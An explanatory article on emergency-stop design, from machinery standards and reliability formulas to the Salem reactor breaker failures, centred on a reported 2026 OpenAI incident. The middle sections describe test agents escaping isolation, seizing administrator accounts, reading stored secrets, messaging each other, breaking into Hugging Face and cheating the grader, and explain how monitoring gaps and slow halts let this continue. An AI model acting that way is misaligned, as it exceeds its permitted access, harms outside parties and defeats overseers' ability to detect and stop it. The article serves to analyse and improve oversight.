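# Emergency shutdown and override of AI systems: design, testing and separation from routine operation

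## What an emergency stop is and how its reliability is measured

An emergency stop is a control that halts a system quickly when normal control has failed. The most familiar one is the red button, usually shaped like a mushroom, on presses, lathes, conveyor lines and robot cells. Nuclear reactors, oil platforms and fuel depots have larger versions, some of which trigger automatically. Operators also need one for an AI agent, which is an AI model connected to software tools that let it take actions, when it does something they did not intend and ordinary instructions no longer correct it.

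Much of the difficulty in building such a control comes from how rarely it is used. Drivers notice faults in a car's brakes because they use them every day. An emergency stop that is first used after three years can break in the first month and look no different for the remaining thirty-five months.

### The red button and the controls around it

When an operator switches a machine off routinely, the controller finishes its cycle, parks the tool and shuts down. This routine stop runs through the same controller as the start command, so it works only as long as the controller carries out commands. An emergency stop is for when the controller fails to do so, or when waiting for the cycle to end would be dangerous, for example because someone's sleeve is caught in the rollers.

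An interlock is a device that automatically blocks or stops an operation unless a set condition holds, such as a closed door or an empty cell. For example, a product manual for an industrial robot controller, reproduced in ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes sensors that detect a person's presence and feed inputs for a "protective stop", which the manual lists separately from the emergency stop.

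An override is a human action that replaces or cancels what an automatic system is doing, as when an operator takes a robot out of automatic mode and moves the arm by hand. Pressing the emergency stop button is an extreme form of override. A bypass, by contrast, is the deliberate, usually temporary, disabling of a safety device, often for testing or maintenance. For example, a technician bypasses an interlock when he bridges the contacts of a door switch to watch the gears turn with the door open. If he forgets to remove the bridge, the machine still runs normally but without the interlock's protection.

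*Safety of machinery* (2015), published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO 13850, sets the international rules for emergency stop buttons. A single human action must trigger the stop, and the function must be available at all times. It must override every other function in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression. Each button stops the whole machine by default. Designers may limit each button to part of the linked machinery if stopping all of it would create new hazards or needlessly disrupt production, but the person at the button must then be able to tell what it stops. The standard exempts hand-held machines and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

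One ISO clause calls for a design in which the decision to press the emergency stop "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". Someone who must first work out what else will stop along with the machine will hesitate while the hazard continues. The clause is demanding because designers must settle those effects in advance.

The button must also latch, staying down mechanically after it is released. If it sprang back, a worker could hit it and let go to pull a colleague clear, and the controller, still holding a start command, would set the rollers turning again. Under the ISO rules, the stop lasts until somebody resets it by hand, and no start command may take effect before then. Manual reset and mechanical latching became mandatory with the previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), which also allowed a reset only at the place where the stop began, so that somebody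 has to go there to clear it.

Resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine. The reset only makes a restart possible, and a separate, deliberate command has to follow. Deciding that the danger is over is a different judgement from deciding that production may resume, and the two are often made by different people who see different parts of the equipment. ISO also notes that no one may treat a pressed button as protection against an unexpected start, so a mechanic who climbs inside the machine needs some other safeguard.

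Another standard, IEC 60204-1 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covers the electrical equipment of machines and defines how a machine comes to rest. *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, a note from the manufacturer Schneider Electric, summarizes the definitions. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the moving parts at once, and they coast to rest. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the drives bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts it. A category 2 stop leaves the power on even at standstill, and *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, rules it out for stopping in the event of danger.

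The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment. A heavy saw blade may keep spinning long after power is cut, so a braked category 1 stop can be faster. But braking requires the drive and its electronics to keep working for a few more seconds, whereas a category 0 stop requires almost nothing to work. Stopping can also cause harm. A magnetic clamp drops its workpiece if it loses power, so ISO allows such auxiliary equipment to stay powered.

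ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers from using it in place of guards and other safeguards. This is because a fence around the machine protects people without anyone having to act, while the button helps only if someone notices the danger, is within reach and presses it in time. Even then, the injury may already have begun.

### Fail-safe design, independence and voting

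A device is fail-safe if loss of power, signal or response leads to the safe state. In the usual emergency stop circuit, the machine can run only while current flows. Pressing the button interrupts the current, as does a cut cable or a dead power supply. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 also requires "direct opening action", in which the movement of the button forces the contacts apart, so that the stop does not depend on a spring.

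Stopping the machine whenever current is lost protects only against faults that resemble a loss of signal. If a relay downstream welds shut or a valve sticks open, the machine can keep running even after the current is lost. Reliability engineers therefore classify faults by whether they would prevent a stop (dangerous) or cause one (safe), and by whether they are evident or hidden. Dangerous hidden faults matter most for an emergency stop.

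A drawback of fail-safe design is the spurious trip, a shutdown when there is no danger. For example, a single loose wire halts the line. Spurious trips reduce production, and if they happen every week, somebody will be tempted to bypass the device.

Voting is the standard way to limit spurious trips without giving up protection. In a two-out-of-three arrangement, three sensors measure the same quantity and the system stops when at least two signal a stop, so one sensor can neither prevent a stop by failing silently nor cause one by raising a false alarm. If, for example, each sensor independently gives a false alarm on one day in a hundred, a plant with one sensor trips needlessly three or four times a year. A plant with two sensors, either of which can trip it, does so about seven times a year, and a plant with two-out-of-three voting does so about once in nine years. Requiring two sensors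 out of two would reduce spurious trips further, but the stop would not work if either sensor failed silently.

Voting only works if the sensors do not all go wrong together. An emergency stop is independent if a fault that disables normal control cannot also disable the stop. Separate wiring, power and computers help achieve this. Diversity adds further protection by using different mechanisms for the same safety function, such as an electronic switch and a hydraulic valve, so that one kind of fault cannot disable them all.

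Diversity matters especially where there is software, because two copies of the same program have the same bugs, so duplication does not protect against them. Lundteigen (2026) recounts in *Functional Safety* that many engineers in the 1980s doubted that programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. Relay circuits were easier to understand and check, while software faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them, and later updates could introduce new ones. The industry has since found ways to use programmable controllers for safety, but they require far stricter development and testing.

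### The chance that an idle device does not work

The usual measure of a standby device's reliability is its average probability of failure on demand (PFD). A demand is any occasion when a person or system needs the emergency stop, and the PFD is the chance that the stop fails to work then. The measure suits devices that face no more than about one demand a year. Between demands, only proof tests, which are periodic tests for hidden faults, reveal those faults.

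The basic formula takes a few lines, which follow Lundteigen's *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (2026), a lecture text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which dangerous hidden faults arise, per hour, and let τ (tau) be the number of hours between proof tests. Right after a test the device works. The chance that it has failed by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt,

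where the approximation is good as long as λt stays well below 0.1. The chance thus climbs in a nearly straight line from zero until the next test, when a repair brings it back to zero. A demand can come at any moment in the interval, so the figure of interest is the average height of that line:

PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ F(t) dt ≈ (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2.

The same result follows without calculus. A fault is about equally likely to arise at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. The device therefore spends a fraction λτ/2 of its life broken without anyone knowing.

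A device with one dangerous hidden fault per million hours, a typical order of magnitude for industrial equipment, averages one such fault in 114 years of service. If it is tested every year (8,760 hours), λτ is 0.00876 and the PFD is about 0.0044, so the stop fails on roughly one demand in 230. If the same device is tested every ten years, the PFD is about 0.044, or one demand in 23. The longer test interval accounts for the entire tenfold increase.

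The formula holds if the failure rate is constant, every test finds every fault, and every repair leaves the device as good as new. Real equipment may not meet these conditions. A constant failure rate is a reasonable assumption for electronics but a doubtful one for mechanical parts as they age.

Industry turns such figures into requirements using the safety integrity levels (SIL) of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. The bands below appear in the slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024). The last column gives the risk reduction (1/PFD), which is how many times rarer accidents are than demands.

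| Level | Average PFD | Risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

By its PFD alone, the device falls in the SIL 2 band with yearly tests and in the SIL 1 band with a test every ten years. To qualify for a level, it must also meet that level's requirements for hardware architecture, software development and working procedures, because, as Lundteigen explains, the PFD leaves out some types of failure and rests on uncertain data. Engineers regard PFD claims below 0.00001 as unrealistic, and some industries do not use SIL 4, the highest level, at all.

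### Two devices and a shared cause

An obvious way to improve on 0.0044 is to install a second device in parallel, such as two shutdown valves on one pipe, either of which can stop the flow. If they fail independently, the chance that both have failed by time t is (λt)², and its average over the interval is

PFD ≈ (λτ)²/3.

The divisor is 3, rather than the 4 that squaring λτ/2 would give, because both valves are tested at the same time, so their probabilities of having failed rise together and are both highest late in the interval. With the same failure rate and yearly tests, the result is about 0.000026, or one failure in about 39,000 demands. On paper, adding a second valve of ordinary quality raises the function from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

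The word carrying that result is "independently". In a common-cause failure one cause disables several supposedly separate devices at once: the same corrosion, a shared power supply, one technician who makes the same mistake on both valves in one afternoon. The simplest model of this splits the failure rate in two. A fraction β (beta) of each device's faults come from a cause that takes out all the devices together, and the remainder arise separately. For two devices,

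PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2.

The second term is the formula for a single device because a shared cause makes both devices fail together. With β at 10%, the first term is about 0.00002 and the second about 0.00044. The total is about 0.00046, roughly eighteen times the figure for independent devices, and the shared cause accounts for over 95% of the total.

Adding more devices of the same kind hardly improves reliability. The table gives the probability of failure on demand (PFD) for devices that are tested yearly and have one dangerous hidden fault per million hours. Lundteigen calculates the columns for independent devices and for devices where 5% of faults share a cause. The 10% column uses the same formulas.

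| Arrangement | Independent | 5% shared cause | 10% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| Two, either one sufficient | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 0.00046 |
| Three, any two needed | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | 0.00050 |
| Four, any one sufficient | 0.0000000012 | 0.00022 | 0.00044 |

The last row is somewhat too pessimistic because, in the model, every shared cause disables all four devices, while a real one might disable only two or three. A Norwegian refinement of the method multiplies the shared-cause part by 0.3 for four devices. The 10% figure would then be around 0.00013, which is still roughly a hundred thousand times the figure for independent failures.

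Textbook values for the share of failures that are common-cause run from 1% to 10%, and for a long time they rested mostly on expert judgement and nuclear data. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and separated independent failures from shared ones. It proposed values between 11% and 20%, with 12% for emergency and process shutdown valves, where the industry's own handbook had assumed 5% to 7%. The installations differed widely, and a few had no common-cause events at all for some equipment groups, so an average from six sites is a rough guide. Still, the handbook values were clearly too low, and the 10% assumed here is, if anything, slightly low for this equipment.

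Designers can lower β through separation and diversity. A checklist in the machinery standard IEC 62061, which Lundteigen reproduces, awards points for such measures, including 5 for separately routed signal cables, 8 for different technologies, 10 for different physical principles and 9 for an analysis that finds and removes shared causes. A design with 35 points or fewer gets a β of 10%, and one with 86 or more gets 1%. For the pair of valves, going from 10% to 1% would cut the PFD from 0.00046 to about 0.00007, nearly a sevenfold reduction, without improving either valve. The points are a convention among experts and should not be treated as measurements, especially since the Norwegian field values for β are all above 10%, the top of the scale.

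A complete emergency stop is also a chain. A sensor detects the danger or a person presses a button, logic passes the command on, and a relay or valve acts. The PFD of the whole chain is approximately the sum of the PFDs of these parts. Lundteigen works through an example with three voting sensors, one logic unit and two valves. If the parts fail independently, the total is about 0.00075. If 5% of sensor faults and 10% of valve faults have a shared cause, the total is about 0.0022, and more than half of that comes from faults shared by the two valves. By the bands above, the shared causes lower this design from SIL 3 to SIL 2, although Lundteigen's text places both totals in SIL 2.

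These calculations all assume that the demand arises independently of whether the stop works. That assumption needs checking for an emergency stop, because the demand often arises from a failure of normal control. Suppose that one demand in ten comes from a fault that also disables the stop, such as a crash of the computer that runs both the stop and the normal controls. The stop then fails on at least one demand in ten, however good its components are and however often they are tested, so it misses even SIL 1, which requires a PFD below 0.1. A stop that runs through the normal controls can easily have this problem, and no proof test on a healthy system would reveal it.

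None of these numbers is a forecast for a particular device. Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) warn in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* that uncritical calculation can produce "highly unrealistic figures", and they recommend using the results to compare designs and follow trends. The comparison between 0.000026 and 0.00046 is still sound because it depends far more on β than on the exact failure rate.

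### How an idle safety device is lost

An emergency stop can fail after years on standby because of a hidden fault, wear or human neglect. A hidden fault may be there from the start, if somebody installed the device in a way that could never work, and it persists if the tests do not exercise the broken part, as with the blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Wear raises the failure rate λ, so a test interval that was adequate for a new device becomes too long for an old one. The shutdown breakers at the Salem nuclear plant, which did not open in 1983, are an example.

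Neglect is the hardest to put into a formula. People postpone tests, leave a bypass in place after maintenance, or stop responding to a signal that has sounded too often. Psychologists call the last of these habituation, and both hospital alarms and AI permission prompts produce it. The formula can account for a postponed test with a larger τ, but it doesn't capture a forgotten bypass, which raises the PFD to 1 until somebody notices it.

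## OpenAI, July 2026: how long it took to stop the runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their isolation and broke into outside systems, mainly those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks. After the company began halting the runs, it took ten more days to find and shut down the last known copy of the models still in service.

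The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. A run normally ends when the agent succeeds, gives up or uses up its computing allowance. These agents rarely gave up, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Most agents had already obtained the right string by cheating, but many kept going for days because they wrongly believed that the grader required more. The runs were not going to end by themselves in time, so people had to stop them from outside.

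### The timeline

The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one stage of its training, and inference means running a model after or between stages of training.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of a shared internal service. They take it offline. |
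| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | The monitoring tool raises a new alert. |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Responders begin to stop the active ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation from running at all and connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. |
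| 23 July | OpenAI has reports that all workloads using the model family are down. It locks the models' weights. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and inference of the main model involved and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds one more checkpoint of the family in service and shuts it down. |

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident. The evaluation was blocked by then, but parts of the model family were still running.

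### Detection, decision and reach

OpenAI first halted runs on 19 July, 22 days after the alert of 27 June, and took another ten days to shut down the last checkpoint. The whole period consists of the time until somebody noticed, the time until somebody decided to stop the runs, and the time until the stop reached everything it was meant to reach.

OpenAI took eleven days to detect the agents' activity after they regained internet access on 8 July. The whole break-in at Hugging Face happened in that time and had been over for six days when the alert came. The agents' separate activity in OpenAI's own network triggered the alert, and the company says this activity was not part of the chain of events that led to the break-in. Without it, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face had made the break-in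 public on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data.

In June, by contrast, detection worked, but responders made the wrong decision. Agents obtained administrator rights on the shared service on the evening of 26 June, and the next day the tool raised an alert after detecting a port sweep, a systematic search for open connections on other machines. Responders correctly linked the sweep to the evaluation but advised against stopping. OpenAI does not explain why. They may have taken the sweep for a normal part of a hacking test. If so, human judgment of what looks suspicious is a poor safeguard in hacking evaluations.

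Eight days later, an outage forced a response. Responders removed the service the agents had been misusing but left the models unchanged. Some of those models had been trained while the improper access was available, and their agents found another way out within about a day of the restart. In late May, an internal team had seen agents reach the internet and leave each other messages, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of that activity. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that such early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response, and in its summary, published the same day, that they "should" have.

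On 19 July the decision to stop the runs took five hours and 34 minutes, including the time to trace the alert to its source. Agents kept working during that time. At 14:43 they were reading 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from an internal store. At 16:48 one of them created an administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the first halts, an agent completed its assigned test task.

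The secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool. OpenAI reports no use of them to keep the tool from detecting activity. But an emergency stop that waits for an alert depends on the sensors behind that alert, so agents that can switch off those sensors can prevent the stop even if every halting command still works.

The shutdown took ten days to get from the first halts to the last checkpoint, and that delay probably did the least harm. OpenAI cut off outbound network access for workloads in the research environment from 20 July, at least initially, and it attributes no damage to the late checkpoint. The most harmful delay was in June, in deciding to stop the runs. A halt on 27 June, kept in place until somebody understood what the agents were doing, would have come two weeks before the break-in.

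### One more checkpoint

The events of 23, 25 and 29 July are hard to reconcile with a single, complete stop. If all workloads of the family were down on 23 July, little should have been left to stop two days later. The order of 25 July also covered derivative models, which OpenAI had developed from the original, and this may explain part of the discrepancy. The report does not resolve it, and says only that the workloads "were reported shut down" on 23 July.

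The checkpoint of 29 July had little traffic. A search for heavy use finds the busy copies first, so a checkpoint with few users is easy to overlook, even though it can do the same things as one with many. It can be left running even when the halting mechanism works, because a command to stop every copy on a list does not stop a copy that is missing from the list.

An operator therefore needs an inventory before the emergency. For a model family, it would have to show which checkpoints exist, where each is stored, which services can load it, what is running now and which later models descend from it. ISO requires that the person at an emergency stop button be able to tell which part of a linked installation it stops. Without the inventory, a responder who orders "this model family" to stop doesn't know what the order covers and cannot tell a complete stop from a nearly complete one. Compiling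 the inventory during the incident delays a complete stop, in this case by several days.

Stopped runs also leave behind accounts, credentials and message storage. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. The account created at 16:48 on 19 July remained until 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after the halts began. Also on 19 July, agents running a different internal model found key material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes this episode. Ending the original run would not have prevented it, so the inventory has to include accounts and credentials as well as models.

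OpenAI did have a much broader stop. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused frontier inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It examined the workloads one by one before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. A broad stop needs less of an inventory because operators don't have to tell one model from another. But it disrupts research far more, and OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays" to its own. People will hesitate longer to use such a stop than one that halts a single model family.

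### What OpenAI changed, and what it was still building

By late August OpenAI had announced a set of remedies, some already in use and others not yet built.

| Remedy | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Round-the-clock paging of staff for the most severe alerts | Working |
| Pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Working, as an instruction to staff |
| Automatic termination of evaluations when paged staff do not answer | In development |
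| Company-wide tooling to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task | In development |
| Named decision rights for stopping and restarting | In development, as part of a new response protocol |
| Fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases | A stated "end goal" |

The 30-minute rule most directly addresses the failure of 27 June, when a run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Safety, security and research staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show that the alert is a false positive. On 19 July, a pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come by 12:33, two hours before the agents were reading the store of secrets.

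The rule still depends on people to answer, agree and act. It will not be fail-safe in practice until a missing response triggers a stop without human action, which the automatic termination is meant to do. The company-wide tooling would help a stop reach runs faster, but it could catch a stray checkpoint only if someone had labelled that checkpoint as belonging to the type being halted.

OpenAI plans a protocol that will specify who may pause or terminate an activity, isolate a system and approve its restoration. The events of 7 July show why approval of restoration matters. Evaluations resumed that day after responders had repaired the shared service, but before the leaders in charge understood what the agents had been doing with it. For machines, ISO treats resetting a stop and commanding a restart as separate steps, and the same separation would have been useful that week.

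The process starts with an alert, and OpenAI has greatly extended the monitoring that produces alerts. Much of this monitoring examines the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every step, then pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which are slower and use more computing power. The aim is to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. Adding the 30 minutes allowed for staff gives about an hour before a pause, plus the time to carry it out. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of that spent on the inference it monitors. In August it required the system for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident.

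OpenAI claims that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim rests on the company's own retrospective test, which it ran after using what it learned from its investigation to make the monitor better at recognizing this type of behaviour. A detector adjusted after an incident should detect that incident, so the result is weak evidence that it would detect the next one. The test does support the narrower point that a monitor must be connected to a run to detect anything in it. OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors before July but did not run them on these evaluations. An alert also does not by itself stop a run, as the one on 27 June had shown.

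### Two and a half hours in September

A real need to stop a run arose less than four weeks after the technical report. On 20 September, an internal research model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. *Durum ciddi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, gives the times from OpenAI's account. The model received an outside reply at 09:50, the monitoring system raised a highest-priority alert at 10:02, and a person acknowledged it at 10:05. The run continued until 12:34.

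Detection time had fallen from eleven days to twelve minutes. Stopping the run took two hours and 32 minutes from the alert, less than half as long as on 19 July, although in September there was only one run to stop. Staff still clearly missed the deadline under the company's own rule, which gave them until 10:32 to establish a false alarm or pause the activity. The run continued for two more hours.

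TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed to take effect and that somebody eventually stopped the run by hand, but it does not explain the failure. The August design suggests one possible cause. A mechanism that terminates a run when nobody answers the page may cancel the shutdown once somebody does, and here somebody answered after three minutes. If that happened, the acknowledgement removed the automatic protection without requiring anyone to decide whether the run should continue. A safer design would keep the countdown to shutdown running until a responder either halts the run or records why it may continue.

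The delay led OpenAI to revise its response procedures, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report. The company also found earlier cases of outside contact by the same route, and its monitoring had not flagged all of them as severely as it should have. Some alerts had been misinterpreted because the agent didn't get the information it was seeking, which made it look as if it hadn't made outside contact. The twelve minutes of 20 September may therefore make the system look better than it is, since they describe a case it caught.

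OpenAI permanently stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference of its most capable models. *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) quotes OpenAI's conditions for restarting, which were confirmation that the gap was closed and further red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades made after July had proved insufficient. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that US lawmakers were pushing for AI kill switches at the time.

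### The restart in October

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning training and internal inference of its frontier models on 1 October, after improving its monitoring and shutdown systems and making other fixes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* gives the length of the pause as eleven days, which puts its start on the day of the incident. The wider pause began later, so other runs may have been stopped for less time.

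Most of what OpenAI has made public about the restart concerns containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own barriers. Those agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some connection to the outside, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, and OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access. This should mean the emergency stop is needed less often, but it does not make the stop faster or more reliable. Even a successful red-team exercise against a network barrier does not show how long responders would take to halt a run.

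OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had extended its monitoring to all internal deployments that use tools. This makes it less likely that a little-used checkpoint runs unobserved, provided the monitoring cannot be evaded. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that evaluate AI safety, had found weaknesses, which they reported on 22 October. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

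## Salem nuclear plant, 1983: shutdown breakers that did not open

In February 1983, a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey failed to shut down automatically twice in three days. The protection system detected the problem and sent the right signal at once, but the two circuit breakers at the end of the chain failed to open, and operators had to shut the reactor down by hand. This differs from the OpenAI case, in which people were slow to notice the trouble and act on it.

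### How a reactor trip works

Salem 1 is a pressurized water reactor built by Westinghouse. Its control rods absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction stops when they are fully inserted. During operation, electromagnetic mechanisms hold the rods above the core. If the power to these mechanisms is cut, the rods fall into the core under their own weight within a few seconds. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a reactor trip or a scram. The design is fail-safe in one respect, because a blackout also releases the rods.

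The power for the rods passes through two trip breakers in series, so the reactor shuts down if either one opens. Each breaker at Salem had two devices that could open it by lifting its trip bar. The undervoltage attachment has a coil that holds back a lever as long as the coil receives 48 volts. When the voltage disappears, the lever moves and lifts the bar. The shunt attachment has a coil that lifts the bar only when it receives 125 volts. *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (Houston, 1983) points out that the shunt is therefore not fail-safe, although it draws on a reliable supply backed by batteries.

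The automatic signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, while the manual switch in the control room operated both the undervoltage and shunt attachments. *Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) reports what US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff found about this arrangement and the failures. The rules did not require the shunt attachment to meet safety-grade standards, and the plant's safety analysis did not assume it would work.

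### 22 and 25 February

On 22 February, part of Salem 1's electrical system lost power while the plant was switching it from an outside supply to its own. The feedwater controls failed as a result, and about 20 seconds later the water in a steam generator had dropped to the level that triggers an automatic trip. The operators had spent those seconds assessing the plant, and they decided to trip the reactor at about the same moment. One operator pulled the J-shaped handle off the manual switch and had to put it back before he could use the switch.

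The manual trip came so soon after the automatic signal that nobody noticed the signal had failed to open the breakers. The operators did not record which alarm came first before clearing the panel that showed it. A computer had printed the sequence of events, but the plant had no formal procedure for reviewing a trip, and nobody read the printout closely enough to notice the failure. The plant restarted the reactor with both breakers still defective.

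Three days later, during startup, the water level in a steam generator again fell too low. The protection system sent its signal, but both breakers stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about 30 seconds later, according to the bulletin the NRC sent to other plants. They were responding to other instruments, and took about half an hour to realize that the automatic trip had failed. An NRC team arrived the next day, and its questions led the company to re-examine the printout from 22 February and discover the first failure. The NRC later fined the plant's owners $850,000, then its largest fine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*.

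Both times, the manual trip shut the reactor down because the switch also powered the shunt coils, which the safety analysis had disregarded.

On 25 February the operators spent half a minute checking before they acted, for several reasons. Those interviewed by the NRC could not say whether a red light on the protection panel meant that a trip was needed or that one had already happened. They also distrusted the alarm panel because neighbouring panels had given trouble. The control room had more than twelve different alarm sounds, although the recommended limit was nine. So the operators confirmed each alarm on another instrument before acting, which is reasonable for ordinary alarms but delays an emergency stop. The revised procedure required them to trip the reactor as soon as the panels showed a demand for a trip, without first evaluating the state of the plant. By the same reasoning,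 ISO's rule for machines is that pressing an emergency stop should not require weighing the consequences.

If a reactor keeps running without enough feedwater, the coolant heats up and its pressure rises. According to NRC's *Issue 75 Generic Implications ATWS Events Salem Nuclear Plant*, the pressure could rupture the cooling system or distort valves needed for emergency cooling. In the worst case NRC staff examined, the pressure stayed within design limits if the turbine was shut off within about 90 seconds, even without a reactor trip. The operators at Salem therefore had some time to respond, but only because they were watching and acted without the automatic system.

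### Why the attachments stuck

Dircks lists five possible contributors to the failure of the undervoltage attachments: dust and dirt, lack of lubrication, wear, more frequent operation than they were designed for, and nicks in the latch surfaces from repeated operation. Friction could have jammed the latch completely or reduced the lever's force until it could no longer lift the trip bar, which takes up to 31 ounces (about 880 grams) of force.

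The NRC staff describe these causes in one passage as cumulative, with no main cause, but they conclude that the predominant cause was excessive wear, accelerated by poor lubrication and maintenance. Either way, maintenance was clearly inadequate, because the plant had no specific procedure for maintaining the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance on them since they were installed.

Westinghouse, which had supplied the breakers, examined one attachment and found a bent spring, a missing washer and a badly adjusted screw, but no excessive wear. It blamed maintenance rather than design or manufacture, a conclusion in which it had an obvious interest. The examination was also weak evidence on friction, because someone had lubricated the device and worked it by hand after the failure, which Westinghouse acknowledged would have masked a friction fault.

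The NRC's consultant, Franklin Research Center, found rough latch surfaces on the original attachments, and Westinghouse had added hand polishing to the manufacturing process in 1973. A decade after Salem, another attachment of the same model failed. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 93-09* reports that Westinghouse traced this failure mainly to latch surfaces that its factory had not finished properly, although inadequate lubrication had first appeared to be the cause. The later failure makes it more plausible than Westinghouse allowed in 1983 that manufacturing contributed to the failure at Salem, but does not prove it.

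Of the factors that contributed to the failures, frequent operation is the most directly relevant to how an emergency stop should be tested. Before the failures, the plant tested each breaker's undervoltage attachment every two months and exercised the breakers weekly through their shunt attachments. The weekly exercise wore each breaker by about 50 extra operations a year but could not reveal a fault in the undervoltage attachment, because the shunt bypasses it. How much this wear contributed to the failures is unknown. The NRC gave the company six months after the restart to determine how many operations the breakers could withstand, so nobody at the plant had been working to a limit.

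Trip breakers had already failed at Salem's second reactor. One failed in a test in August 1982, and on 6 January 1983 one of the reactor's two breakers stayed closed during a real trip. The company blamed the January failure on dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage attachment. Technicians then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on Salem 1 under the supervision of a Westinghouse representative, but did not follow the manufacturer's latest recommendations. The Salem 1 breakers worked correctly in trips on 20 February, two days before the first double failure.

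The January work orders classed the breakers as unrelated to safety, so the quality assurance department did not review the job. Staff decided which work needed such a review by checking the plant's master equipment list, and the breakers were missing from it. The rules required staff to consult the engineering department when equipment was not listed, but nobody did. When the company later reviewed about 15,670 work orders marked as unrelated to safety, it found only 35 clear errors under the old rules. This low error rate offered little reassurance, because the misclassified equipment included the breakers that performed the last step of the automatic shutdown.

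### The rules that followed

The NRC treated the Salem failure as a possible problem at other plants. NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-18* (1983) alerted operators to failures of trip breakers with undervoltage attachments at San Onofre units 2 and 3, found in March. In July, the NRC sent every reactor operator Generic Letter 83-28, NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983). The agency asked for a systematic review after every unplanned shutdown, correct classification of safety equipment, up-to-date information from manufacturers, and tests after maintenance. It also called for regular maintenance, life testing and periodic replacement of the trip breakers. Westinghouse plants also had to connect the automatic shutdown signal to the breakers' shunt attachment.

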